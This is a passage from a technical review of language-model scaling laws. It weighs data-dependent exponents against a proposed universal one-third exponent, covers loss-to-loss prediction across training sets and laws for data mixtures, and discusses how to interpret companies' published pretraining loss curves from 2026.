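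A stricter test plotted loss against the amount of data separately for each context length n. The theory implies that these curves should coincide if the amount of data is divided by n^(2q) and the loss is multiplied by n^h. For most of the models, they closely did. For one architecture on TinyStories, the curves matched best with q between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. At q = 0.65, the formula would give β = 0.25, although that model's learning curve still agreed with β = 0.185.

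The evidence that the two texts have different exponents is weaker. The predictions differ by 0.044, only about 1.6 times their combined uncertainty. The measured intervals are clearly separate when the fits use the first five points but overlap when they use all the points. The WikiText statistics are also rough, since the estimate of h relies on the first three context lengths and the estimate of q excludes distances above 32 tokens, where the correlations follow a different curve. Both texts are in English, and the models could use only a few tens of tokens of context. The theory has not yet been tested on code, another language or documents with long-range structure.

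The low values of β also need careful interpretation, because Cagnetta and colleagues apparently fitted the total loss without subtracting a floor. They estimated h in the same way. If the true β were 1/3 and half of the loss were reducible, such a fit would give about 0.17, close to the values in the table. Subtracting a floor would raise h as well, so the formula might still hold with larger exponents. The measurements are therefore better evidence for the link between the statistics and the learning curve than for 0.14 or 0.19 as exponents of the reducible loss.

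### Exponents fixed by the model

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper from June 2026, Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore borrow an idea from physics. Very different materials can follow power laws with the same exponent near a phase transition, because the exponent depends only on a few general properties. Physicists call such a group a universality class. Liu and Gore propose that current language models form one too, with the loss

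L = E + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

τ is training time, with each step weighted by its learning rate. The width m is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network, and ℓ is the number of layers. The training text can change E and the three coefficients, but not the exponents.

#### Why training time has an exponent of one third

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, traced this exponent to the last step of a language model. The network gives each token i a score y_i, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

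p_i = e^(y_i) / Σ e^(y_j)

To give one token a probability near 1, the network must score it far above all the others. Scores are usually small at the start of training, so they have to grow.

The researchers studied a single layer that learns to copy the probabilities of a fixed layer with much larger scores. Suppose the learning layer already ranks the tokens correctly, and only the overall size s of its scores still has to grow. Most of the remaining loss then comes from cases where the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. As s grows, smaller differences are enough to separate the two tokens, so the share of undecided cases falls as 1/s, and the loss falls at the same rate.

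The slope of the loss with respect to s is therefore proportional to 1/s². Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes s in proportion to this slope:

ds/dτ is proportional to 1/s²

In the solution, s grows as τ^(1/3), so the loss falls as 1/τ^(1/3). Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much training. Learning slows down because the gradient shrinks as the predictions sharpen, not because the learner lacks examples, since the supply of fresh examples in these experiments was unlimited.

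The data need only two properties. The correct probabilities must be peaked, with most of the weight on a few tokens, and there must be close calls between tokens, such as "dog" and "cat" after "my favourite pet is a". How often these close calls occur affects the coefficient. The exponent was also about one third when the researchers gave the data a power-law structure, added layers, or used images of handwritten digits.

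The exponent could still depend on the text through the second condition. If close calls became steadily rarer as the gap between the two scores approached zero, the loss would fall as 1/s² and the same calculation would give an exponent of 1/2. Liu and colleagues accept that other classes with different exponents could exist, but see no reason to expect this case in natural language. Whether it could arise in code or standardised legal text is an open question.

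#### Width, depth and the number of parameters

The width term comes from superposition, the tendency of networks to represent more features than they have dimensions. The features then share directions and interfere with one another, which Liu and Gore expect to add an error proportional to 1/m. For depth, they cite evidence that layers make similar small corrections. If the errors in these corrections are independent, they average out, and the remaining loss falls as 1/ℓ.

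A model of this kind has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed number of parameters, the loss is lowest when m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ), so the best shape stays the same as models grow. Width and depth then both grow as N^(1/3), and the two terms combine into one. If the number of tokens is proportional to training time, the formula becomes

L(N,D) = E + A/N^(1/3) + B/D^(1/3)

This is the usual two-variable law with α = β = 1/3. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)³ at every compute budget, and with this ratio the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6). The training text would still affect planning, because a 10% increase in B alone raises the best ratio by 33%. But a developer moving to a new language would only need to estimate E, A and B, which takes as few as three well-chosen runs if the measurements are precise.

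#### Fits to three families of models

Liu and Gore compared their formula with three sets of published models. The first is Pythia, a public family with saved copies from many stages of training. The second is the set of Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed, and the third comes from the study that introduced the flexible Farseer law. Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in their main fits and let them vary as a check.

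| Models | Data in the check | Exponents when free to vary | Best tokens per parameter, fixed exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Saved copies of four models | Time 0.31 to 0.37 | 60 |
| Chinchilla | 235 runs | Data 0.34, width 0.87, depth 0.97 | 36 |
| Farseer | 324 runs | Data 0.35, model size 0.30 | 21 |

The data and time exponents are very close to one third. The others are less certain. The width exponent is 0.87 with a standard error of 0.06, which puts it about two standard errors below the predicted 1. The Farseer exponent for model size is about three standard errors below one third. Pythia has only eight models, and the width and depth fit uses the six largest. In the Farseer family, width is always proportional to depth, so these runs cannot separate the width and depth terms.

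The choice of runs may also have helped the formula fit. Liu and Gore left out 10 Chinchilla runs with very little data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest losses, since the formula should hold only for well-trained models. They chose how many runs to exclude by making the constants of the fixed-exponent fit as precise as possible, and choosing this way tends to keep the runs that agree with the formula. Videau and colleagues found a data exponent of 0.24 when they fitted the usual law to 404 runs, probably the same set before exclusions.

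The mechanism also doesn't fully match the Pythia results. The scores in these models first grew at about the predicted rate but later stopped growing, while the loss kept falling with an exponent near one third. Liu and colleagues attribute the later improvement to changes in the direction of the parameters instead of their size. They saw something similar in their single-layer model but could not derive the exponent for this case.

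Most importantly, none of these fits isolates the effect of the training data. The three model families differed in training data, but also in tokenizer, architecture and settings, and all three were trained on general mixtures. The claim that data changes only the coefficients is therefore inferred from the mechanism. Liu and Gore list controlled changes to the data as future work.

### Could both accounts be right?

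Liu and Gore suggest that the theories describe different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens, and the exponent depends on the data, which would explain the values of 0.14 to 0.19 from language statistics. Once the predictions become peaked, the softmax effect dominates and the exponent rises to one third.

An early stage with a data-dependent exponent is possible, but the theory of the softmax effect does not predict one. The single-layer model approaches flat target probabilities exponentially, and when the targets are peaked, its loss falls linearly early in training. Neither case gives a power law, so the data-dependent exponent would have to come from some other mechanism.

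The proposed order is also hard to explain if both effects act at the same time. Suppose that a shortage of data adds a term to the loss proportional to 1/D^0.185, that slow optimisation adds one proportional to 1/D^(1/3), and that the two are equal at 1 billion tokens. The optimisation term would be 2.8 times as large as the data term at 1 million tokens, and smaller by the same factor at 1 trillion. The data-dependent exponent would then appear late in training rather than early. For the proposed order to hold, the shortage of data must stop limiting the loss at some point.

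Cagnetta and colleagues compared models tuned to do as well as possible on small datasets, whereas the Pythia exponents come from tracking individual models through training, so the two sets of measurements are not from early and late stages of the same training runs either. The missing floor may also account for much of the numerical difference.

Training on repeated text could help distinguish between the accounts. If the number of training steps is the limit, going through the same text again should lower the loss almost as much as new text, provided that the original collection is varied enough. If the limit is the amount of evidence about rare items or distant correlations, repetition should soon stop helping. The Hindi and Swahili results of Longpre and colleagues show that repetition loses its value in small collections, but not whether this also happens with trillions of varied tokens.

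### Which measured exponents fit badly

The clearest conflict with universality comes from translation. Liu and Gore's formula gives an exponent of 1 on any test text when models are enlarged by adding layers. Ghorbani and colleagues enlarged their models this way and found very different exponents for German written by Germans and German translated from English. The comparison is not exact, because their models had a separate encoder and decoder, but measurement noise is unlikely to explain the difference.

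Code is another difficulty for universality, which requires the best number of tokens per parameter to stay constant as the budget grows. In Luo and colleagues' fit, that number rises. But Yang and colleagues' seven-language fit departs from one third in the opposite direction, so the two studies together are weaker evidence against universality than either would be alone.

Other apparent conflicts may come from how the exponents were fitted. The exponents in ATLAS varied widely between languages, but some also changed a lot when only the vocabulary changed. Back-translated text had a lower data exponent than human translations, but the fitted formula had no separate term for irreducible loss. If back-translation raises the irreducible loss, the fitted exponent would be lower even if the exponent of the reducible loss stayed at one third.

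In the random-walk experiments of Barkeshli and colleagues, the loss followed a power law even though the data contained none. This agrees with universality and counts against the rare-item model as a general explanation. But the exponents were far above one third and changed with the size of the graph, so the data clearly influenced them. The models were small, however, and the universality formula is meant for large, well-trained ones.

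Hoffmann and colleagues found similar compute-optimal splits for web pages and code, but this does little to distinguish universality from the rare-item model. The optimal number of parameters grows with compute C as C^0.50 for both datasets under universality, and as C^(1/(1 + gz)) in the rare-item model. With g = 0.8, raising z from 1.3 to 1.9 doubles the data exponent but lowers the exponent of C only from 0.49 to 0.40.

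Artificial grammars would allow a more direct test. In the experiment by Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, the exponent predicted from the hierarchy happened to equal the universal value of one third. For a grammar with twice as many symbols and the same number of rules, their formula predicts one half, while universality would still predict one third if the new grammar kept peaked probabilities and enough close calls.

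## Predicting losses on one dataset from another

A developer who has a scaling law for web pages and wants to train on code may not need a full new set of training runs. If a simple curve relates the losses on the two kinds of text, a few runs on code are enough to fit the curve, and the developer can then use it to convert the web-page law into one for code.

### Eliminating computation

Suppose a developer trains separate models on two datasets, and each loss falls as a power law in the amount of computation C:

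L_0 = E_0 + A_0/C^p

L_1 = E_1 + A_1/C^q

The first equation gives the computation needed to reach any loss L_0:

C = [A_0/(L_0 − E_0)]^(1/p)

Substituting this into the second equation removes C:

L_1 − E_1 = K (L_0 − E_0)^κ

Here κ = q/p and K = A_1/A_0^κ. This loss-to-loss curve is a shifted power law, meaning a power law between the two losses after subtracting their floors. If the datasets have the same exponent, κ is 1 and plotting one loss against the other gives a straight line. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.2, κ is 0.67, so when the reducible loss on the first dataset halves, the reducible loss on the second falls by only 37%.

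A change that improves training efficiency equally on both datasets does not shift the curve. For example, if an optimizer halves the computation needed to reach any given loss, models trained on a given budget end up further along the same curve.

Real models vary in both parameters and tokens, so researchers pair models that have the same N and the same D. The usual two-variable law does not survive the conversion, because raising A/N^α + B/D^β to the power κ does not give another sum of this kind unless κ is 1. The law that Gordon, Duh and Kaplan fitted to translation models does survive, once it has a floor:

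L(N,D) = E + [(N_c/N)^(α/β) + D_c/D]^β

Raising the bracket to a further power κ multiplies β by κ. The ratio α/β inside the bracket stays the same, so the same factor also converts α.

### Six training sets and 528 models

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six datasets. FineWeb consists of web pages, FineWeb-edu of educational web pages, Starcoder of code, and ProofPile 2 of mathematical and scientific text. SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus combine several sources. The models had between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and the largest training budget was 4.84 × 10^19 operations. For each dataset, the researchers also trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 20 times that budget and left it out of the fits.

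They compared the losses in three ways.

| Curve | Models | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | Two, trained on different datasets | Each model's loss on its own dataset |
| Train-to-test | One | Its loss on its own dataset and on another text |
| Test-to-test | Two, trained on different datasets | Both models' losses on the same third text |

Shifted power laws described all three relations and usually extrapolated well to the large models. The test-to-test curves were the noisiest.

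#### Exponents within 13% of each other

Only the train-to-train curves compare the scaling laws of the datasets themselves. Across all pairs, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13. Both extremes came from predicting between Starcoder and SlimPajama, one in each direction. So even between pure code and a general mixture, one exponent was only about 13% larger than the other. The exponents fitted to English and French in ATLAS would give a κ of 1.56.

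K varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72, and both extremes came from predictions between SmolLM Corpus and ProofPile 2. K is the reducible loss on the new dataset when the reducible loss on the old one is 1, so these datasets differed much more in their coefficients than in their exponents.

Pairing losses is less sensitive to some errors than comparing exponents from separate fits. If the training recipe held back the small models, for example, it probably did so on both datasets, and much of the error cancels. Errors in the floors do not cancel, because Brandfonbrener and colleagues took the floors from a separate fit to each dataset. Two datasets might both follow the reference law from the first table in this report, with a floor of 1.70 and a reducible loss that falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If the fit puts the first dataset's floor at 1.65, κ comes out at 1.13 even though the exponents are equal.

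An error in the floors cannot turn a straight line into a curve, however. The researchers report that straight lines extrapolated substantially worse than the fitted curves, so at least some of the exponents probably do differ. Liu and Gore's universality proposal requires κ to be exactly 1 for every pair. The measured values are near enough to 1 that a developer could use it as a first guess, but they don't confirm the proposal.

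#### The same best model size

If a train-to-train curve rises, and the loss on the second dataset depends only on the loss on the first, then the model size that gives the lowest loss on one dataset at a given compute budget also gives the lowest loss on the other. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive this from their formula, but it is true of any rising curve. It held roughly across their six datasets, and they warn that it may fail for others.

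Hoffmann and colleagues' similar splits for web pages and code agree with this, but the filtering study by Ardalani and colleagues does not. According to their published constants, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens of the starting text would reach the same loss as one with 300 million parameters trained on about 30 billion tokens. If offensive pages were removed from the training text, the smaller model's loss would be 12% lower than the larger one's. On a train-to-train plot, the two pairs of same-size models would have the same horizontal position but different heights, so no single curve could pass through both.

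Ardalani and colleagues trained enough models on each version to draw this plot. If the points lay close to one curve, the large differences between their best splits must come from the fitting. If they scattered by more than the noise between repeated runs, a train-to-train curve could not safely convert a law from one filtered text to another. The plot needs no fitted floor or exponent, so it would avoid most of the problems that make the published constants hard to interpret.

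#### What a model learns about other text

The train-to-test curves have a different floor, which is the loss an ideal model of the training text would have on the other text. The loss on the other text approaches this floor as the loss on the training text approaches its own. Brandfonbrener and colleagues estimated the floor by evaluating all 88 models trained on one dataset on the other text and fitting a scaling law to the results.

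In many cases, however long a model trained on one dataset, its loss on another would stay well above what models could reach by training on that other dataset directly. This was true even of SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus, which look fairly similar.

Most of the curves between training sets were close to straight lines. The clearest exceptions were those predicting loss on pure code from loss on text with little or no code. For these curves, κ was above 1, so each further improvement on web pages came with a smaller improvement on code. Kaplan and colleagues had treated such relations as linear, but they had only tested text such as books and Wikipedia, where a straight line fits well.

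On multiple-choice exams, κ was often below 1, and the loss on the correct answers fell faster as the models got better at predicting their training text. The researchers suggest that the knowledge needed for these questions is rare in the training data, so models learn it late. They did not test this, but Held and colleagues' results for academic subjects show how much such trends can differ between topics.

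#### Eight runs in place of 88

To see how many new runs a conversion needs, Brandfonbrener and colleagues took all 88 models trained on one dataset and only eight small models trained on another. They used the eight pairs to estimate K, κ and the new floor, then converted the old law. For comparison, they fitted all five constants of an independent law to the same eight models. They scored each law on all 88 models from the new dataset.

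The converted laws had an average R² between 0.986 and 0.991, depending on the new dataset. Laws fitted to all 88 new models were only slightly better, at 0.987 to 0.992. The independent laws fitted to eight models had an R² of 0.93 to 0.98 on five datasets and 0.45 on the sixth.

The gain is real, but part of it comes from having fewer constants to estimate. The test also covers only model sizes already in the grid. Loss varies a lot across those sizes, which makes a high R² easier to reach. The test gives little evidence of how accurately the method estimates the exponent or how well it would predict the loss of a much larger model.

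A second experiment did test a larger model. The researchers used eight small runs on a new dataset, plus small runs and the 3.3-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-edu, to predict how well a model of the same size trained on the new dataset would do on four sets of questions. The table gives the average error in the predicted loss on the correct answers.

| Method | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | MMLU humanities | MMLU STEM |
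|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the old models' loss on FineWeb-edu | 1.6% | 10.2% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| From the old models' loss on the same questions | 1.2% | 17.6% | 23.1% | 6.4% |
| Curve in computation, new runs only | 1.7% | 14.3% | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| Full scaling law, new runs only | 2.1% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Assume the new dataset changes nothing | 9.2% | 24.8% | 11.0% | 11.5% |

(HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, and ARC-Easy consists of school science questions.)

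Predictions based on the loss on FineWeb-edu were more accurate than a simple curve based on computation for three of the four sets, though for one of the three the difference was only a tenth of a percentage point. Predictions based on the loss on the questions themselves were much less reliable, because that loss is noisy for both the old and the new models. The main advantage of the loss-to-loss methods is that they can use a large run the developer has already completed, which provides some information about the curve at large scale.

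### Training data moves the curve more than the model does

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2025) investigates what determines a loss-to-loss curve. The researchers varied the pretraining data, architecture, model size and optimizer settings to see whether the relation between a model's losses on different texts changed.

The pretraining data determined the curve. Model size, optimizer settings and even large changes in architecture had little effect. One such change was replacing a transformer like Llama with Mamba, which keeps a running internal state instead of looking back at earlier tokens. The researchers advise developers to choose data that suits their target tasks and an architecture that trains efficiently.

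We would expect this from the derivation if architectures differ mainly in efficiency. A better architecture lowers the losses on both novels and code, which moves a model along the curve. But a change in the training data can lower one loss while raising the other, and the model then moves off the curve.

The finding therefore does not imply that architecture has no effect on the loss, nor does it settle whether the exponent of an ordinary scaling law depends on the training data. When both losses come from the same model, new training data can move the curve by changing how well the model would eventually predict each text, even if every exponent stays the same. Only curves that pair separately trained models, each tested on its own dataset, give direct evidence about whether the exponent depends on the data.

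The result is still useful for interpreting studies of a single model family. It suggests that the relative positions of the financial and general curves measured by Caillaut and colleagues are due to their training mixture, and that another architecture trained on the same mixture would probably have shown a similar pattern. It gives no reason to expect that pattern with a different mixture.

### Laws that take the mixture weights as an input

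Loss-to-loss curves treat each dataset as a unit. Developers who combine many sources usually want to know what happens when they change each source's share of the data, and a set of training runs for every combination would take too much compute.

#### An exponential law

In *Data Mixing Laws*, published in 2024, Ye and colleagues propose a formula for the loss on domain i when the training text comes from M domains:

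L_i = c_i + k_i exp(t_i1 r_1 + t_i2 r_2 + … + t_iM r_M)

The mixture weights r_1 to r_M add up to 1. The constant c_i is a floor on the loss, and k_i sets the size of the remaining loss. Each t_ij describes how domain j affects predictions of domain i, and a lower value means domain j helps more. The formula applies to one model size and one amount of training.

With two domains, only the difference between the two values of t matters. If t_11 is 1 lower than t_12, moving ten percentage points of the training text from the second domain to the first cuts the reducible loss on the first by 9.5%. This percentage is the same whether the first domain's share rises from 0 to 10% or from 80 to 90%.

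To choose a mixture for a large model, Ye and colleagues first train small models on a sample of mixtures. For each mixture, they use ordinary scaling laws to extrapolate the loss to more training steps and then to a larger model. They fit the mixing law to these extrapolated losses and look for the mixture weights with the lowest predicted loss. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of the mixture they chose matched a model trained on the default mixture for 48% more steps.

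That is a good result for choosing weights, but a formula can identify a good mixture without predicting its loss precisely. Near the best mixture, small changes in the weights barely affect the loss, so a law that is somewhat wrong about the optimum can still give a mixture with close to the lowest loss. Any error in the extrapolations also carries over into the nested method's predictions, and such errors can be large when the exponents are estimated from only a few small runs.

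The formula is least convincing when a domain makes up a very small share of the training data. In the translation models of Fernandes and colleagues, a language pair with 5% of the training examples effectively had more than 15% of the model's parameters. A domain's first few per cent of the training data thus seem to help far more than the same amount added later, whereas in the exponential formula equal increases have the same proportional effect.

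#### A power law for language families

He and colleagues use a power of the share instead. In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, also from 2024, the loss on a family of related languages that makes up a share r of the training data is

L = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β)/r^γ

Every doubling of the share cuts the loss by the same percentage. If the exponent γ were 0.1, for example, going from 5% to 10% would lower the loss by 7%, and so would going from 40% to 80%. In experiments with over 100 models on 23 languages in five families, the best shares for models with 85 million parameters also worked well at 1.2 billion.

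This law handles small shares better than the exponential, but its predicted loss becomes infinite when the share is zero. A model trained only on English would predict German badly, but its loss would still be finite. The law also divides the floor by r^γ, so even with an unlimited model and unlimited training data, a family with a small share would have a higher loss than one with a large share. It is hard to see why the share should still matter with unlimited text in every language.

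He and colleagues assume that the loss on a language family depends on that family's share of the training mixture and not on which other languages fill the rest. Grouping related languages makes this more plausible, because much of the transfer between languages then happens within a family. But in ATLAS, adding separate terms for three other languages raised R² on unseen mixtures from 0.66 to 0.82, which suggests that the rest of the mixture matters too.

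#### Does the best mixture change with scale?

*Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor et al., 2025) includes the mixture weights in the two-variable law. In the simpler version, the mixture adds a separate term to the loss and leaves A/N^α and B/D^β unchanged. The best mixture is then the same for every model size and amount of data, so a developer could find it with small models and use it for larger ones.

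In the second version, the mixture also changes A and B, so a source that helps small models most may be less useful to a large one, and the best mixture weights can shift with scale. Both versions keep α and β the same for all mixtures. The researchers applied them to language models, models that combine text and images, and vision models. They used small runs to predict losses for larger models and new mixture weights.

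Ardalani and colleagues found that the best proportion of rewritten text changed with scale, and only the second version of the law can describe that change. Whether a developer needs its extra constants depends on how different the sources are. The simpler law might be enough for two filtered web crawls, but a few per cent of textbook-style text could have a large effect on a small model and little effect on a large one.

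The scaling laws of Shukor and colleagues and of He and colleagues assume that the exponents do not depend on the mixture. Their successful predictions are evidence that this is a workable approximation, but the fits did not test whether the exponents vary. Fernandes and colleagues let the exponents vary with the mixture weights and found little change, though only for translation and only for model size.

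### A record of losses on one company's code

Loss-to-loss curves and mixture laws also help with a newer kind of forecast. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022. A base model is a language model after its first and longest stage of training, pretraining, in which it only learns to predict text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use this loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. (Perplexity is e^L, so its logarithm is the ordinary cross-entropy loss.)

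The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis by the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the losses plotted against release dates. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

#### Would other text show the same acceleration?

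A loss-to-loss curve can show how much of this trend should carry over to, for example, novels. Let L_0 be a model's loss on the code and L_1 the same model's loss on novels. If the two follow a shifted power law, the rates at which they fall over time are related by

rate of L_1 = Kκ (L_0 − E_0)^(κ−1) × rate of L_0

If κ is 1, the rate for novels is K times the rate for code both before and after February 2026, so the acceleration would still be sevenfold, though the rate of 0.156 a year would change. Other values of κ change the acceleration moderately. If the reducible loss on code were half as large in the second period as in the first, the acceleration on novels would be about 7.7-fold with κ at 0.88, about 6.5-fold with κ at 1.13, and still fivefold with κ at 1.5.

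This calculation assumes that all the models were trained on the same mixture of text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that a loss-to-loss curve depends on the training distribution, and a company is very unlikely to have used the same mixture from 2022 to 2026. If OpenAI had raised the share of code in early 2026, the loss on code would have dropped by more than the curve implies, while the loss on novels might have stayed the same or risen. The record covers only code, so we couldn't tell from it whether this had happened.

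*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the amount of code in the training mixture as an example of the unglamorous work that may still improve pretraining. Developers also have good commercial reasons to improve their models' programming, so they could realistically shift the mixture towards code. The resulting progress at predicting code would be real, but a forecaster could not assume the same progress on other kinds of text.

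#### How much better data can contribute

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate improvements in data from improvements in models. They combined public model designs and public text collections, both from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using up to 10^19 operations. Because the training data varied, they compared the models on ten sets of mostly multiple-choice questions rather than by their losses on a fixed text.

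At the largest budget, the newer data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, and adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores.

The result shows that changes in training data can have a large enough effect to cause a trend like OpenAI's, but not that they did so in 2026. Patel and Han point out that careful selection may matter less for large models, which can learn from a broader range of text. Another limitation is that their tests were multiple-choice questions, and text chosen because it helps with such questions may improve predictions of a company's code much less.

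Their reason for avoiding loss does not apply when someone uses OpenAI's record to measure how well each model predicts a fixed text. The loss is a valid measure of that, whatever the model learned from. It is misleading when someone treats it as a measure of prediction in general, or attributes the whole change to better models.

#### Time on the horizontal axis

The record also differs from a scaling law in what it plots. If L = E + A/C^p, the loss falls over time at a rate of

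p (L − E) × g

where g is the yearly growth of the natural logarithm of C. With steady growth in computation, the fall should gradually slow down, because the reducible loss shrinks. A sevenfold acceleration therefore requires computation to have grown much faster than before, or something other than computation to have improved.

Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation, which would show whether the newer models lie further along the old curve or on a lower one. Without the computation, the slope of the recorded losses doesn't provide an estimate of the scaling exponent for code or any other text.

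In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests an explanation for the acceleration that requires no new kind of progress. By this account, OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up its pretraining. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and much more computation in quick succession. The comment presents this as the default explanation unless a better one is found, not as an established fact. If it is right, much of the acceleration is a delayed catch-up, and extending the steep line for several years would overestimate future progress.

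The slow first period fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, and that the larger GPT-4.5 did about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Two straight lines summarize such a record conveniently, but the first line averages over a long plateau and one unusually large model.

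#### Tokenizer and test sample

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz is concerned that the published losses may not be adjusted for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so each token may cover more code on average, which would raise the loss per token.

Such an error would make progress before 2026 look too slow. Suppose, for example, that the loss was about 0.5 per token and the new tokens covered 5% more code. The change would add 0.025 to every later loss, about a third of the total fall in the first period. Correcting for it would lower the acceleration from sevenfold to roughly fivefold. The tokenizer change came long before February 2026, so it could have exaggerated the break but not created it. Reporting bits per byte would remove the problem.

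The sample of code is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI, has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. A small sample makes the level of the loss uncertain, but much of that uncertainty cancels when the models are compared, because they all predict the same tokens. A harder problem is that one company's code has its own libraries and conventions, and models may improve on these at a different rate than on code in general.

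#### Comparing two companies

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a corresponding curve for Anthropic in December. Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He sees drawbacks in using it to limit development, among them that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write working programs.

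Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The formula for the rates supports this when κ is near 1 and the training mixture stays the same, because changing the unit or the test text then mostly rescales the curve. If only one company shifted its training mixture towards code, even the shapes could differ for reasons unrelated to the companies' overall progress.

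Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. That would put companies' losses on the same scale, but someone would still have to choose the text. If the test set were code, a company that trained mostly on code would reach any agreed limit sooner than an equally advanced company with a broader mixture. They also point out that a company could raise its measured loss without making its model less capable by changing its tokenizer or adding certain training data.

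Pachocki lists the unknown floor as one of the difficulties. A further fall of 0.05 in the loss on the code would remove half of what remained to be learned if the current loss were 0.1 above the floor, but only a tenth if it were 0.5 above.

Scoring the existing models on more texts would answer several of these questions without new training. The most informative texts to add would be novels, news in several languages and code from other companies, with all losses measured in bits per byte. If the losses on all the texts began to fall faster in early 2026, a shift towards code could not be the main explanation. If only the losses on code did, the acceleration would reflect the training mixture more than pretraining as a whole.
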